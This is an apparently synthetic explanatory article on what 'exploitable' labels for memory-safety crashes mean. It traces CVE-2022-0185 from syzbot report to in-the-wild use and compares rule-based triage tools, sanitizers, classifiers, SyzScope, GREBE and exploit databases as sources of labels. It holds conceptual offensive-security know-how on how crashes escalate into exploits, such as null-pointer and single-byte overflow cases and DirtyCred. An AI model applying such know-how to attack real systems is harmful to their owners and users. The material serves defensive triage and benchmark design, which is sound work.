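# Ground truth for whether a memory-safety crash is exploitable

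## What an exploitability label claims about a crash

A memory-safety crash occurs when a program reads or writes memory it should not and fails as a result. Typical causes are buffer overflows, in which a program runs past the end of a block of memory, and the use of memory the program has already freed. These bugs matter for security because an attacker who controls the stray read or write can sometimes do more than crash the program, up to running their own code on the machine. Many crashes never give an attacker anything more, and identifying the dangerous ones is part of triage, the sorting of bug reports by urgency.

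Human experts, rule-based tools and AI systems all judge whether a given crash can be exploited. Scoring these judgments requires a label, which is the answer the scorer treats as correct. Labels come from published exploits, severity scores, expert opinion, reports of real attacks and exploits that researchers build to label crashes. The people who keep these records use "exploitable" to mean rather different things. A Linux kernel bug from 2022 illustrates the differences well because its public history is unusually full.

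### One overflow, from crash to attack

Fuzzing means feeding a program many mutated inputs and noting which ones make it fail. Syzkaller is Google's fuzzer for the Linux kernel, and a bot named syzbot emails its findings to developers. According to syzbot's *KASAN* thread (2021), on December 31, 2021, the kernel function legacy_parse_param wrote one byte just past the end of a 4,096-byte block on the heap, the region where software allocates memory as it runs.

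A stray write of one byte may cause no visible failure. The test kernel exposed this one because it included a sanitizer, a set of checks that the compiler adds to a test build to report illegal accesses as they happen. According to LLVM, the compiler project behind the widely used AddressSanitizer, the tool detects errors including out-of-bounds accesses, uses of freed memory and double frees, and makes programs run about half as fast. KASAN is the kernel's counterpart. A sanitizer report gives the kind of access, its size, its location in memory and the chain of function calls that led to it.

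The first message from syzbot reported a stray write of 1 byte and came without a reproducer, an input that triggers the failure again. Fifteen minutes later the bot had one, and this time the stray write was 92 bytes long. Both sizes came from the inputs the fuzzer happened to use, and neither is a limit of the bug, which is the mistake in the source code. Will (2022), one of the people who disclosed the bug, explained in *Linux kernel* that the function checks whether new data will fit by subtracting. Once the block is nearly full, the result wraps around to a very large number, and data of any length passes the check.

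A week after syzbot's report, a team that plays hacking competitions hit the same fault while running Syzkaller itself. According to Hack The Box's *CVE-2022-0185* (2022), a case study by a team member, the team found the crash on January 7, had its first working exploit on January 8 and a stronger version on January 9, and reported the bug to the maintainers on January 11. Public disclosure followed on January 18. The CVE Program's *CVE-2022-0185* shows that Red Hat reserved a CVE number, a public identifier for a vulnerability, on January 11 and published the entry a month later.

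*Expected Exploitability* (Suciu, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a proof of concept, which triggers the bug, usually by crashing or hanging the target, from a functional exploit, which achieves the full security impact that the bug allows. Most later work follows this distinction. The reproducer from syzbot is a proof of concept. The team's programs were functional exploits: one made an ordinary user of Ubuntu 20.04 an administrator, and another broke out of a container, an isolated compartment for running software, on an operating system that Google had hardened against attack. Exploit primitives are a stage between crash and exploit. They give an attacker partial powers, such as writing a chosen value to a chosen address.

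People use these terms more loosely than the definitions allow. The Hack The Box timeline lists the January 8 program as a "PoC", although that program already gave its user administrator rights. *Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis* (2026) makes the opposite error. It describes an AI agent that found a flaw in the image library libtiff, and it treats a sanitizer report of a one-byte read past a heap block as confirmation that the flaw "was exploitable". Labels based on the wording of these two documents would be wrong in both cases, with the working exploit marked as a mere PoC and the unproven flaw marked as exploitable.

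### Four questions behind one word

Whether an exploit can exist is a technical question that can be answered only for a stated build, attacker and set of mitigations (defenses that leave the bug in place but make it harder to exploit). The answer for the kernel bug therefore differs between a desktop, a locked-down container and a phone. The build must be version 5.1 or later without the January 2022 fix. The attacker needs a particular administrative privilege, but, as Will noted, only inside the current namespace, and on many systems an ordinary user can create a new namespace and hold the privilege there. Google's test lab allowed this. Google's *Roses are red, Violets are blue* (2022) points out that the default policy for containers does not, so an attacker confined by that policy could not use the same route. The bug's Android entry in the open-source vulnerability database OSV, *PUB-A-213172369*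 (2022), describes an attacker who already has System privileges.

Mitigations also affect whether a crash is exploitable, or at least how much effort exploitation takes. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, a 2026 paper on AI agents that hunt for bugs, contrasts a hardened Linux kernel with FreeBSD, an operating system that by default lacks kernel address randomization and stack canaries (guard values that reveal when the stack has been overwritten). Exploitation on FreeBSD takes little beyond a working memory-corruption primitive, so a label assigned on one system is weak evidence about exploitability on the other.

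Whether someone will develop an exploit depends on people as well as code. Suciu and colleagues define exploitability as the likelihood that a functional exploit will appear, and they update the estimate as write-ups and new techniques come out. In the kernel case, it took a day. Money may have helped, since Google was then paying between 31,337 and 50,337 dollars for exploits that worked against its test lab, and it lists this bug among the submissions. If the same mistake had been in a program with no bounty and few users, it might have been years before anyone tried to exploit it.

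Whether attackers use an exploit also depends on patching delays, network defenses and what the attackers are after. Empirical Security, a company that works on predicting exploitation, counts about 1 in 40 published vulnerabilities as ever exploited in the wild. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that a published CVE will be exploited within 30 days, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. Because the score is a forecast, it can be well below 100% even for a bug that attackers have already exploited. OpenCVE's *CVE-2022-0185* (2022), in a copy from August 2026, lists an EPSS score of 25.2% alongside a note that attackers have exploited the flaw.

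The usual measure of the harm a successful attack would do is CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which turns answers about access and impact into a score from 0 to 10. Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching more precision* describes CVSS as a measure of how bad a flaw could be in theory, and warns that a flaw scored 9.8 that nobody exploits is a different problem from one scored 7.2 that is under attack that morning. Some schemes record exploitation and impact separately. Under SSVC, a method for deciding how urgently to act on a vulnerability, CERT/CC defines exploitation status as none, public proof of concept or active, while CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, treats technical impact as its own entry, close to CVSS severity.

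On January 1, 2023, a year after syzbot's first message, the answers for the kernel bug stood as follows.

| Question | Answer on January 1, 2023 | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Can an exploit exist? | Yes for an ordinary user on unpatched Ubuntu 20.04; on Android, only for an attacker with System privileges | Build, attacker, mitigations |
| Will someone develop one? | Yes, the team had done so in January 2022 | Nothing, once an exploit exists |
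| Will attackers use one? | No listing as exploited | Attackers' choices, patching delays |
| How much harm would follow? | High: CVSS 8.4 | The role of the affected system |

The security firm Mandiant later saw a group it tracks as UNC5174 exploit the bug during a campaign that spanned October and November 2023 and February 2024. CISA (2024) added the bug to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog on August 21, 2024, 31 months after the public disclosure. Suppose an AI system had read syzbot's report on New Year's Day 2022 and answered "exploitable". The answer would have been correct immediately if the label meant that an exploit can exist, but it would have counted as a false alarm for more than two and a half years if the label came from the KEV catalog.

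A working exploit proves that a crash is exploitable for the build and attacker it was tested on. The lack of a known exploit doesn't prove that a crash is unexploitable, because people may not have tried to write one, or may have succeeded and kept it secret. Most "not exploitable" labels therefore lack the proof that "exploitable" labels have, which Suciu and colleagues call a class bias. Proofs that a bug is harmless exist for some cases but are hard to obtain.

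### Crashes, bugs and CVE numbers

Fuzzers produce crashes, programmers fix bugs, and most sources of exploitability labels are organized by CVE number. Each conversion between crashes, bugs and CVEs loses information.

The kernel bug produced three sanitizer reports in syzbot's thread within 45 minutes. Two share a tracking ID, and the third has its own because it came from a newer branch of the Android kernel, where the faulty write is on a different line of the file. The thread contains no CVE number. When an engineer replied in January 2022 with the name of the fix, the bot failed to match the message to an issue, and in April 2023 it closed the bug as obsolete because its reproducers no longer worked. A researcher who took labels from that tracker would have labeled the bug unexploitable some months before UNC5174's campaign.

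Automatic grouping of crashes helps only partly. In the lecture *Bugs & Triage II*, Nagy (2024) explains the most popular method, which treats crashes as the same if their top few function calls at the moment of the crash match. The number of calls compared is mostly arbitrary, but using many makes almost every crash look unique, and using few merges separate bugs. The fuzzer AFL's count of "unique crashes" is an even worse proxy for the number of bugs.

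Crash reports can far outnumber bugs. In *FuzzAgent* (2026), an AI system for fuzzing software libraries recorded 1,098 raw crash reports but only 102 confirmed bugs. A rival tool in the same study produced 6,279 raw reports and kept 316 as candidates, of which one was genuine. Many crashes in library fuzzing come from the test program calling the library wrongly, so there is no library bug to exploit. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a benchmark of bug discovery by AI models, awards points for distinct crash signatures, which are not the same as bugs or CVEs. That is reasonable for measuring discovery, but anyone adding exploitability labels would first have to work out which signatures share a cause.

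Repeated crashes also distort a score. If 60 of the 100 crashes in a test set come from one bug, the score mostly measures how well a tool handles that bug.

Many real bugs never get a CVE. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) lists bugs that its fuzzing system found, including five heap buffer overflows, all since fixed, in the image and color libraries exiv2, lcms and libjpeg-turbo. One is listed under a CVE number and the other four only under an issue or commit number. A search of CVSS scores, EPSS or the KEV catalog would find nothing for those four, and a careless dataset builder could take the lack of results to mean "not exploitable".

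A CVE also doesn't mean that anyone found the bug exploitable. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel's CVE team assigns numbers very liberally because almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and this is often not evident when the bug is fixed. Details in a CVE entry can also be misleading. The entry for CVE-2022-0185 gives the affected kernel version as 8.4, which may refer to a Red Hat release, since no Linux kernel had reached that version in 2022. The vulnerable build can't be recovered from that field alone.

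Researchers accept these limits because CVE numbers let them link records from many sources. Suciu and colleagues assembled 103,137 vulnerabilities this way and discarded write-ups that mention more than one CVE, since they could not tell which one the text was about. Their results therefore concern vulnerabilities that somebody had already judged to deserve a CVE number, which are a different population from the unfiltered crashes a fuzzer produces.

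### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a tool judges 100 crashes, each from a different bug, and suppose for now that the truth is known for every one.

| | Truly exploitable | Truly unexploitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool answers "exploitable" | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Tool answers "not exploitable" | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The 16 exploitable crashes that the tool flags are true positives, and the 4 it misses are false negatives. The 8 harmless crashes it flags are false positives, and the 72 it clears are true negatives. The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

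- Prevalence, the share of crashes that are truly exploitable: 20/100, or 20%.
- Precision, the share of flagged crashes that are truly exploitable: 16/24, or 67%.
- Recall, the share of exploitable crashes that the tool flags: 16/20, or 80%.
- Specificity, the share of unexploitable crashes that the tool clears: 72/80, or 90%.
- Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right: 88/100, or 88%.

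Accuracy is misleading when exploitable crashes are rare. A tool that labelled every crash "not exploitable" would be 80% accurate here without finding a single exploitable one. Precision also changes with prevalence, even if the tool stays the same. Suppose recall stays at 80% and specificity at 90%, but only 1 in 40 of 4,000 crashes is exploitable. The tool now flags 80 of the 100 exploitable crashes and 390 harmless ones, so its precision drops from 67% to 17%. Its accuracy rises slightly, to about 90%, while labelling every crash "not exploitable" would be 97.5% accurate. Since the four questions have very different shares of "yes" answers, a precision figure means little without the question and the prevalence.

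Papers name these ratios differently. *FuzzAgent* reports a "false-positive rate" of 99.68% for the rival tool, which is one minus precision: 315 of 316 candidates were wrong. The standard false-positive rate is one minus specificity, the share of all truly negative cases that are wrongly labeled positive. In the table of 100 crashes, the two figures are 33% and 10%, respectively.

All this assumes that the ground-truth labels are correct. In real data, an exploitable crash is often labeled not exploitable because nobody has published an exploit for it, and a tool that correctly flags it is scored as having produced a false positive.

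Maintainers are one group that needs the score, because they have limited time and, as Nagy tells students, fix the most severe bugs first. A false negative delays the fix for a dangerous bug, while a false positive wastes hours of someone's time, so a maintainer will usually want high recall and then as much precision as the team's time requires. The pressure on maintainers is growing. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, which announced that a new version of the forecast would be released on June 15, 2026, presents it partly as a way to cope with the large number of vulnerabilities that AI is expected to find.

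Evaluators who measure what AI models can do also need exploitability labels. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *EXPLOITBENCH*, object that existing benchmarks count a crash as successful exploitation. Their benchmark splits exploitation into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code, and covers 41 bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. They keep V8's mitigations on because disabling them would change the ability under test. The eight public models they tried in spring 2026 triggered crashes routinely, but only GPT-5.5 ran arbitrary code, on a single bug and only with its maker's own command-line tool. Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview did so on 18 of the 41 bugs, a difference that a benchmark stopping at the crash would mostly have missed.

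Mythos Preview failed to exploit the other 23 bugs within 300 turns, each consisting of one round of reasoning and one action. If these results were reused as labels, that failure would be weak grounds for marking another AI system wrong when it judged one of those bugs exploitable, because a stronger model might exploit the bug a few months later.

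## What the crash itself shows, and why harmlessness is hard to prove

The easiest exploitability labels to produce come from the crash itself. A tool examines the program when it crashes, applies a list of rules and returns a rating, so nobody has to write an exploit or wait for a CVE number. But the rating is based on one crash, while the label has to cover everything an attacker could do with the bug.

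### Rules that read the faulting instruction

Microsoft's *The History of the !exploitable Crash Analyzer* traces !exploitable, an extension for the Windows debugger, to a 14-month fuzzing effort at the company before the launch of Windows Vista. That effort included more than 350 million iterations. According to Microsoft's *!exploitable Crash Analyzer Now Available* (2009), the tool groups crashes that look alike and rates each one Exploitable, Probably Exploitable, Probably Not Exploitable or Unknown. In one example, the grouping reduced 57 crashes to 15 distinct issues.

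In April 2012, Foote (2012) announced a Linux counterpart in *CERT Linux Triage Tools 1.0 Released*, an extension for the GDB debugger called "exploitable". CERT, the security center that published it, presents the extension as a way for vendors and analysts to decide which defects found by fuzzing to handle first.

The plugin reads the instruction on which the program failed, whether that instruction was reading, writing or jumping, and the address involved. It compares these facts with an ordered list of about twenty rules. As Foote explains in *exploitable* (2015), each matching rule adds a tag, and the most alarming tag determines the rating. Users can reorder the rules by cutting and pasting lines, so two people may get different labels for the same crash. These are some of the rules in the standard list:

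| What the plugin finds | Rating |
|---|---|
| Failure while returning from a function | Exploitable |
| Write to a bad address far from zero | Exploitable |
| Write to a bad address near zero | Probably exploitable |
| Read from a bad address near zero | Probably not exploitable |
| Read from any other bad address | Unknown |

Fedora's *Review Request* includes a sample run in which a write near address zero matched rule 14 of 21 and was classified as probably exploitable.

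The order reflects what usually happens in attacks. A failed return suggests something has overwritten the address the program goes to next, and an attacker who controls that address controls the program. A write to a strange address suggests an attacker might choose where data lands. Addresses near zero mostly come from a null pointer, one that points to nothing, and an attacker can seldom influence them. Firefox's source code uses similar logic to assign points. The version on Searchfox adds many points for an illegal instruction and more for detected heap corruption. For a bad access, it checks whether the address is close to zero and whether the program was reading or writing.

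All of this rests on assumptions about the attacker. Microsoft's tool treats the data in the faulting instruction as attacker-controlled. When a memory copy fails, it treats the source, destination and length that way too, which Microsoft concedes is probably wrong in most cases. The company accepted the resulting false alarms because it wanted developers to fix such bugs anyway. Attacker control is a fair assumption for a crash from fuzzing, where the bad input arrives the way an attacker's would, but less so for a crash that a customer reports. The rating also leaves out mitigations. "Exploitable" here means roughly that the crash resembles others that turned out to be exploitable. That is useful to a developer with a long list of bugs, but it is a weak basis for scoring anyone else's judgment.

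The rules can also wrongly treat a crash as harmless, mainly when the crash occurs on a read. Microsoft's *Crash Course* advises analysts to assume that an attacker controls nearly all of memory, in which case the failed read could have successfully read the attacker's data. The consequences would then depend on how the program uses that value, which a rule based on a single instruction can't account for.

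Park, Kim and Son (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Prioritizing JavaScript Engine Crashes via Machine Learning*, measured how well the CERT plugin does. They collected 165 inputs that trigger security bugs and 174 that trigger other bugs in the JavaScript engines of Chrome, Firefox and Microsoft's browsers. Running these on several builds of each engine produced 766 crashes.

| Plugin's rating | Crashes from security bugs | Crashes from other bugs |
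|---|---|---|
| Exploitable | 269 | 197 |
| Probably exploitable | 40 | 140 |
| Probably not exploitable | 15 | 52 |
| Unknown | 44 | 9 |
| Total | 368 | 398 |

If the two upper ratings count as "exploitable" and the unknowns are excluded, recall is 95% and precision is 48%. But the plugin flagged 646 of the 713 crashes it rated. Security bugs caused 45% of those 713, so a tool that flagged everything would have had 45% precision and perfect recall. Of the 53 crashes that the plugin left unrated, 44 (83%) came from security bugs, a higher share than among those it called exploitable (58%). Treating "unknown" as "not exploitable" would therefore misclassify most of these crashes.

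The test may have been somewhat unfair to the plugin, because Park and colleagues ran the plugin on crash dumps (saved images of a failed program), and Foote warns that it works much less well on those than on a live process. Still, few specialists seem to have expected much from quick rules. When someone on a security mailing list asked for a fast way to separate exploitable crashes from the rest, Zalewski, who wrote the fuzzer AFL, answered "Nah, not really" in *strings / libbfd crasher* (2014) and offered only a rough guide that he called error-prone.

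### What a sanitizer report proves

A sanitizer report is firmer evidence than a rating because it records something that happened. It proves that this input, on this build, made the program access memory it should not have. It doesn't establish whether an attacker can deliver the input, whether the access could be larger, or whether the attacker can influence the data involved.

A sanitizer can also understate the damage, because fuzzing setups normally stop the program at the first violation. *SyzScope* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2021) explains that this suits fuzzing, since errors that occur after memory is corrupted are further from the original mistake and help little in fixing it. But those later errors may be the ones that matter for judging exploitability. Letting the program continue solves only part of the problem. If the kernel reads a pointer from freed memory and then writes to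 the address it holds, KASAN detects the bad read but may miss the write, because that address can be in valid memory.

Google and Mozilla have used AddressSanitizer's error classes to help rate the severity of browser crashes. When Park and colleagues tried this on their own collection of 446 crashes, 378 fell into two classes too vague to interpret. For the remaining 68, the classes identified security crashes with 76% precision and 60% recall. Nearly all the misses were 16 security crashes labeled as memory allocated by one method and released by another. Park and colleagues had counted that class as harmless because a standard catalog of software weaknesses describes it as unlikely to let attackers run code.

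### Classifiers trained on past verdicts

Since hand-written rules did poorly, some researchers trained classifiers to learn the rules instead. Such efforts were always few and are now mostly of historical interest. *A systematic review of fuzzing based on machine learning techniques* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2019) counted three studies of exploitability among 29 on machine learning in fuzzing. These efforts do show clearly how the meaning of a classifier's output depends on what its training labels mean.

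Park and colleagues trained a classifier, CRScope, on their browser crashes. It uses eight features, including the failing instruction, the function that contains it, the chain of calls that led there and the crash type assigned by the CERT plugin. They trained it on older bugs and tested it on newer ones, as a vendor would have to. Across all three engines, it had 88% accuracy, 89% precision and 86% recall, far better than the plugin. But about half of the crashes in the test came from security bugs. If only 5% did, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 30%.

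The labels came from the vendors. A bug counted as a security bug if it had a CVE number or, for Chrome, if Google had paid a reward for it. For Chrome and Firefox, a bug counted as non-security if it had neither. CRScope therefore predicts whether a browser vendor will treat a crash as a security matter, which is related to exploitability but not the same. Function names and call chains were among the most informative features, which suggests that the classifier learned which parts of each engine tend to contain security bugs. That knowledge would be of little use on an image library or a kernel.

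Some of the vendors' initial verdicts were wrong. Park and colleagues mention two Chrome bugs originally filed as non-security. The mistake went unnoticed for ten months in one case and five in the other, and one of the bugs later received a CVE number. A researcher who collected labels before the mistakes were noticed would have recorded both bugs as negatives.

Tripathi and colleagues had earlier built Exniffer, which learned from 523 crashes, 166 of them exploitable. Always answering "not exploitable" would have been right for 68% of that set. Exniffer uses general features of the failed process, such as whether the stack pointer is valid and what kind of access failed, plus the processor's record of recent branches. Park and colleagues rebuilt it without the branch record and trained it on their own crashes, so this version, like CRScope, learned from vendors' verdicts. It reached 77%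 accuracy and 74% precision. The gap between the two classifiers is probably due in part to CRScope's use of function names, which a general tool can't count on having.

### Other behaviors of the same bug

Rules, sanitizers and classifiers all start from one crash. Two research teams instead investigated what else the same bug could do, both using Linux kernel bugs from syzbot.

Zou and colleagues began with bugs whose first report looked low-risk: a bad read, a warning, a failed internal check or a general protection fault, which is the processor's response to a forbidden access. They called a bug high-risk if it also allowed a stray write, a jump through a corrupted function pointer or the release of memory that should not be released. Their tool, SyzScope, looks for these dangerous operations by first fuzzing each bug for up to three hours, mutating the original input and letting the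 kernel continue after an error. It then analyses the kernel's code for up to an hour, without running it, to trace where data from the bad memory could flow. Finally, it uses symbolic execution for up to four hours, running the code with the bad memory treated as unknown values to work out whether any values would lead to one of the dangerous operations.

| First report | Bugs analyzed | Worse corruption found |
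|---|---|---|
| Read of freed memory or past a block's end | 287 | 137 (48%) |
| Warning, failed check or protection fault | 883 | 46 (5%) |
| Total | 1,170 | 183 (16%) |

Of the 183 bugs, 173 allowed some kind of stray write and 42 allowed a jump through a corrupted pointer. Almost half of the bad reads allowed more than a read, which is the weakness one would expect from Microsoft's advice about reads.

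One example is an out-of-bounds read in the kernel's networking code. Even when a fuzzer lets the kernel continue after the read, the kernel nearly always fails again a few lines later, so the bug looks minor. But if the memory beyond the block contains suitable values, the kernel goes on to write to one address and jump to another, and an attacker can influence both addresses. Zou and colleagues wrote an exploit that made the kernel execute code at an address they chose. The developers had taken almost four months to fix the bug, and it never got a CVE number.

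When the team skipped fuzzing and started from syzbot's original input, SyzScope's other two stages still found worse corruption in all but two of the bugs with a known fix. Most of that corruption evidently lay just beyond the point where the sanitizer had stopped. Fuzzing also made labeling harder, because close to half of the new errors it triggered belonged to unrelated bugs. The team could identify these only by testing the new inputs against the official fix, so it didn't use fuzzing on bugs without one.

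GREBE, the other tool, tries to reach the same faulty code by many routes. It identifies the kernel data structures involved in the original error and steers the fuzzer toward code that uses them. Lin (2023) illustrates this in *Towards Understanding and Reducing Exploitability of Linux Kernel Bugs* with a bug in a virtual network device. If a program switches a certain option on between attaching and detaching the device, the kernel fails on a timer it never set up, and the report shows a protection fault. If the program switches the option off instead, the kernel later uses memory it has freed. Both errors come from the same mistake in the source code, but most analysts would dismiss the first report and worry about the second.

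Lin and colleagues ran GREBE for a week on each of 60 bugs. It found 132 new error behaviors across 38 of them, while Syzkaller, given the same time, found new behaviors for only six. To rate the error types, the team surveyed more than 20 security researchers, who considered memory errors reported by KASAN likely to be exploitable and warnings, null-pointer errors and protection faults less likely. Before the GREBE runs, 44 of the 60 bugs had shown only behaviors in the less likely group. GREBE found a "likely" behavior for 26 of those 44, and the team wrote working exploits for six. *GREBE*, the 2022 paper on which this part of Lin's dissertation is based, reports that kernel vendors who had misjudged some of the bugs quickly adopted the fixes once they heard about the findings.

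One of the six, CVE-2021-3715, had been in the kernel for more than six years when Syzkaller found it, and the report contained only a warning. Developers fixed it without telling the companies that ship Linux, and some distributions stayed vulnerable for another year.

The two studies seem to disagree about warnings and protection faults. SyzScope found worse corruption in 5% of such bugs, and GREBE in 59%. Much of the difference comes from their definitions, because GREBE counts a read of freed memory as "likely to be exploitable" and SyzScope calls it low-risk. GREBE also fuzzed for seven days, while SyzScope fuzzed for three hours or not at all. The 59% comes from only 44 bugs, so neither figure should serve as a general rate. In both studies, more effort led to bugs being reclassified from harmless to dangerous.

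A functional exploit requires more than a high-risk behavior. Zou and colleagues say they don't claim that every high-risk bug is exploitable, and their symbolic execution assumes an attacker can fill the relevant memory with chosen data. Zou, Hao and colleagues note in *SyzBridge* that very few of the kernel bugs found by continuous fuzzing became real exploits against distributions such as Ubuntu and Fedora, even though assessment tools rate hundreds of them as high-risk. Some of those bugs may be unreachable on an ordinary distribution, and perhaps nobody tried to exploit others.

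A single crash therefore shows only the least a bug can do. If a sanitizer reports a stray write, the bug allows at least that write on that build. A stray read or a kernel warning doesn't show the worst the bug can do, so an AI system that calls such a crash exploitable may contradict the report's title but still be consistent with its facts.

### Exploits as programs for an unintended machine

Security researcher Thomas Dullien's *Weird Machines, Exploitability, and Provable Unexploitability* (2017) gives a theoretical explanation for why more effort keeps turning up worse behavior. A programmer has in mind an ideal machine with a limited set of states, such as a user being logged in or logged out, and rules for moving between them. The real computer imitates this machine, but it can also be in a vast number of other states that the programmer didn't intend and that it normally never enters.

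A memory-safety bug can put a program into a state its designers never intended. The program's code keeps running and transforms that state into other unintended states. Whoever supplies the input now influences these steps, and in effect has a new computer whose instruction set is the program's existing code. Dullien calls this a weird machine. An exploit is a program for this machine, written as inputs, that breaks a security property the program would have kept if it had worked as intended, such as "only administrators can read this file."

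A crash is one program for the weird machine, usually one that halts at once. Finding a single program that does something worse is enough to show that a bug is exploitable, but showing that it's unexploitable means ruling out every such program. Such a proof requires a definition of the security property and of the attacker's power, for example the ability to change one bit of memory once. It must then cover every state the corruption could produce and every sequence of inputs the attacker could send afterward. It must also apply to the compiled program on its actual platform, since the source code doesn't determine what lies next to what in memory.

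Even small cases can have too many combinations to test. Suppose an attacker can flip one bit anywhere in a 4,096-byte block and then send five requests, each chosen from 100 options. There are 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 corrupted states and 100⁵ = 10 billion sequences of requests, which makes about 330 trillion combinations. Proving the crash harmless therefore requires finding some regularity in the program that covers them all at once.

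Harmlessness can occasionally be proved. Dullien shows that a programmer can design some software so that an attacker gains no advantage from corrupting memory once. His examples are small programs built for the purpose, much simpler than a browser or kernel. Lin, who also describes kernel exploitation as programming a weird machine, thinks the machine's parts combine in ways too complex for any general formal algorithm and proposes to map it piece by piece.

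Lin's work also shows that a "not exploitable" label based on one year's techniques may be wrong the next, even if the bug hasn't changed. In 2004 Microsoft introduced a defense that marks memory holding data as non-executable, so that attackers could no longer run code they had inserted as data. Attackers responded by stringing together fragments of code already in the program. More recently, Lin and colleagues devised DirtyCred, a general technique that swaps an ordinary user's credentials in the kernel for an administrator's. On a system with its usual protections on, they gained higher privileges with 16 of the 24 known kernel vulnerabilities they tried.

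### Two harmless bug classes that turned out otherwise

Null-pointer dereferences, in which a program follows a pointer to address zero, have long been considered harmless. Cisco Talos' *Exploitable or Not Exploitable* calls most of them useless to an attacker but warns that an occasional one can be used to run arbitrary code. Their reputation for harmlessness depends on nothing being stored at address zero. In August 2009, Tavis Ormandy and Julien Tinnes disclosed CVE-2009-2692, a null-pointer bug in the Linux kernel's networking code that could give any local user administrator privileges. On many systems at the time, an ordinary program could place data at address zero, so a kernel that followed the null pointer would use the attacker's data. Linux now normally reserves the lowest addresses, which makes null-pointer bugs less likely to be exploitable.

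Single-byte overflows can be exploitable, though they looked similarly unpromising, especially where the attacker couldn't choose the byte. In August 2014, Chris Evans of Google's Project Zero security team described an exploit for one in the GNU C library (CVE-2014-5119). The exploit gave a local user administrator rights on a 32-bit version of Fedora Linux, even though the stray byte was always zero and the library's heap included checks for corruption.

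Neither case makes the whole class dangerous, and most null-pointer crashes still aren't exploitable. But a dataset that labeled either class harmless by rule would have had errors concentrated in one bug type, and an AI system trained or scored on it would have learned to miss the same exploitable bugs.

### How much a "not exploitable" label is worth

Because full proofs of harmlessness are so rare, nearly every "not exploitable" label rests on weaker grounds, which datasets seldom record. These grounds vary greatly in strength and are listed below from strongest to weakest. The ranking assumes that someone has actually established the ground, since a claim that code is unreachable is only an opinion if it is based on a quick glance.

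| Ground for the label | What it takes | What can overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can't reach the faulty code | A check of every route from outside input to the code | A route nobody noticed, or a new feature |
| Hardware or the language blocks the harm | A guarantee that covers the whole attack and is switched on | Another platform or setting, or an attack outside the guarantee |
| A bounded analysis found nothing worse | A stated search with its limits and assumptions | A longer or better search |
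| Someone tried to exploit it and failed | A record of who tried, how and for how long | A more capable attempt |
| Nobody has reported an exploit | Nothing | Any attempt at all |

Unreachable code comes first among the reasons to call a crash harmless because no exploitation technique, including those not yet invented, works on code an attacker can't reach. This reason also depends more than the others on the software version. Microsoft notes that a coding error no attacker can reach today may become a vulnerability when developers add a feature that exposes it. A crash that seems confined to test builds may also prove exploitable, and an AI agent has exploited a browser crash that appeared only in a debug build.

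Guarantees from hardware or a programming language can be nearly as strong. When a program in a memory-safe language tries to read past the end of an array, the language stops it before it touches the memory, so the resulting crash involves no corruption. People go wrong when they assume a guarantee covers more than it does. Non-executable memory prevented attackers from running their data as code, but they could still take over the program. Likewise, whether null pointers were harmless depended on a setting.

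SyzScope found nothing worse in 987 of its 1,170 bugs, but these aren't reliable negatives, because its bounded analysis can miss things. Zou and colleagues inspected 83 bugs by hand and found nine for which the tool had missed some dangerous behaviors. In three of the nine, symbolic execution ran out of time at four hours and needed up to sixteen. SyzScope had already rated all nine high-risk on other evidence, so we can't tell from this check how many of the 987 it misjudged. Lowering the threshold that determined when the tool relied on its code analysis to narrow the search made it miss seven more cases. A hand check of 18 of GREBE's bugs likewise found five missed behaviors in four of them, and Lin attributes such misses to thread timing and memory layout, which GREBE doesn't control.

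Failed attempts to exploit a crash rank lower as evidence that it is harmless, because the result depends on the skill and patience of whoever tried. However, a well-documented failure by a strong team can be better evidence than a shallow automated search.

The weakest reason to label a crash harmless, and probably the most common, is that nobody recorded it as a security bug. CRScope's dataset took three graduate students nine months to build, and 139 of its 174 non-security inputs (80%) came from Chrome and Firefox, where the label meant that the bug had no CVE number and no reward. Some of those bugs are surely harmless, and a browser vendor's decision not to treat a report as a security matter is better evidence than no review at all. But the dataset gives every negative the same label, whether an engineer looked closely at the crash or simply closed the report.

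## Public exploits as labels

Public exploits are an obvious source of positive labels because they can show more than a crash: somebody has tried to turn the bug into an attack and posted the result. A researcher looks up each CVE number in one or more exploit collections and marks the bug exploitable if there is an entry. The label's reliability depends on what the collection accepts and whether anyone ran the code.

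### What the collections accept

OffSec, a security training company, maintains the Exploit Database (Exploit-DB), which gathers code from submissions, mailing lists and other public sources. Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya (2026), in *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization*, counted 46,991 exploits there in February 2026. Exploit-DB's *Submissions Guidelines* require "exploit or proof-of-concept code", so a program that only crashes its target qualifies. Contributors must state the software version but can omit the CVE number, and staff test submissions in a lab only when possible.

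Metasploit, a framework that security testers use to attack systems with permission, is much smaller, with 2,628 exploits at the same date. Its entries are stronger evidence that a bug is exploitable, because under Metasploit's *Acceptance Guidelines* an exploit should give its user a shell (a command line on the target), and contributors should list only targets they have tested. Exploits also shouldn't depend on exact timing or on "uncontrollable heap states", which probably excludes some exploits for heap bugs that work only part of the time. The lack of a Metasploit exploit is therefore weaker evidence that a bug is harmless if the bug is a heap overflow than if it behaves the same way on every run.

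Metasploit ranks its exploits by reliability and normally bars memory-corruption exploits from the top rank, which is for exploits that never crash the service. The lowest rank includes exploits that succeed at most 15% of the time, which the documentation calls "basically a DoS" (denial of service). Metasploit also has separate modules that only cause denial of service, and a script that treated every module as a functional exploit would mislabel the bugs those modules target.

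Companies also sell exploit collections, such as Canvas and D2. Their customers presumably expect working code, but researchers who haven't paid can't inspect it.

GitHub doesn't check exploits before hosting them, so anyone can create a repository with a CVE number in its name, whatever the files inside do. It once removed an exploit for ProxyLogon, a vulnerability in Microsoft's email server, but it changed its policy after feedback from security researchers and now generally allows exploit code.

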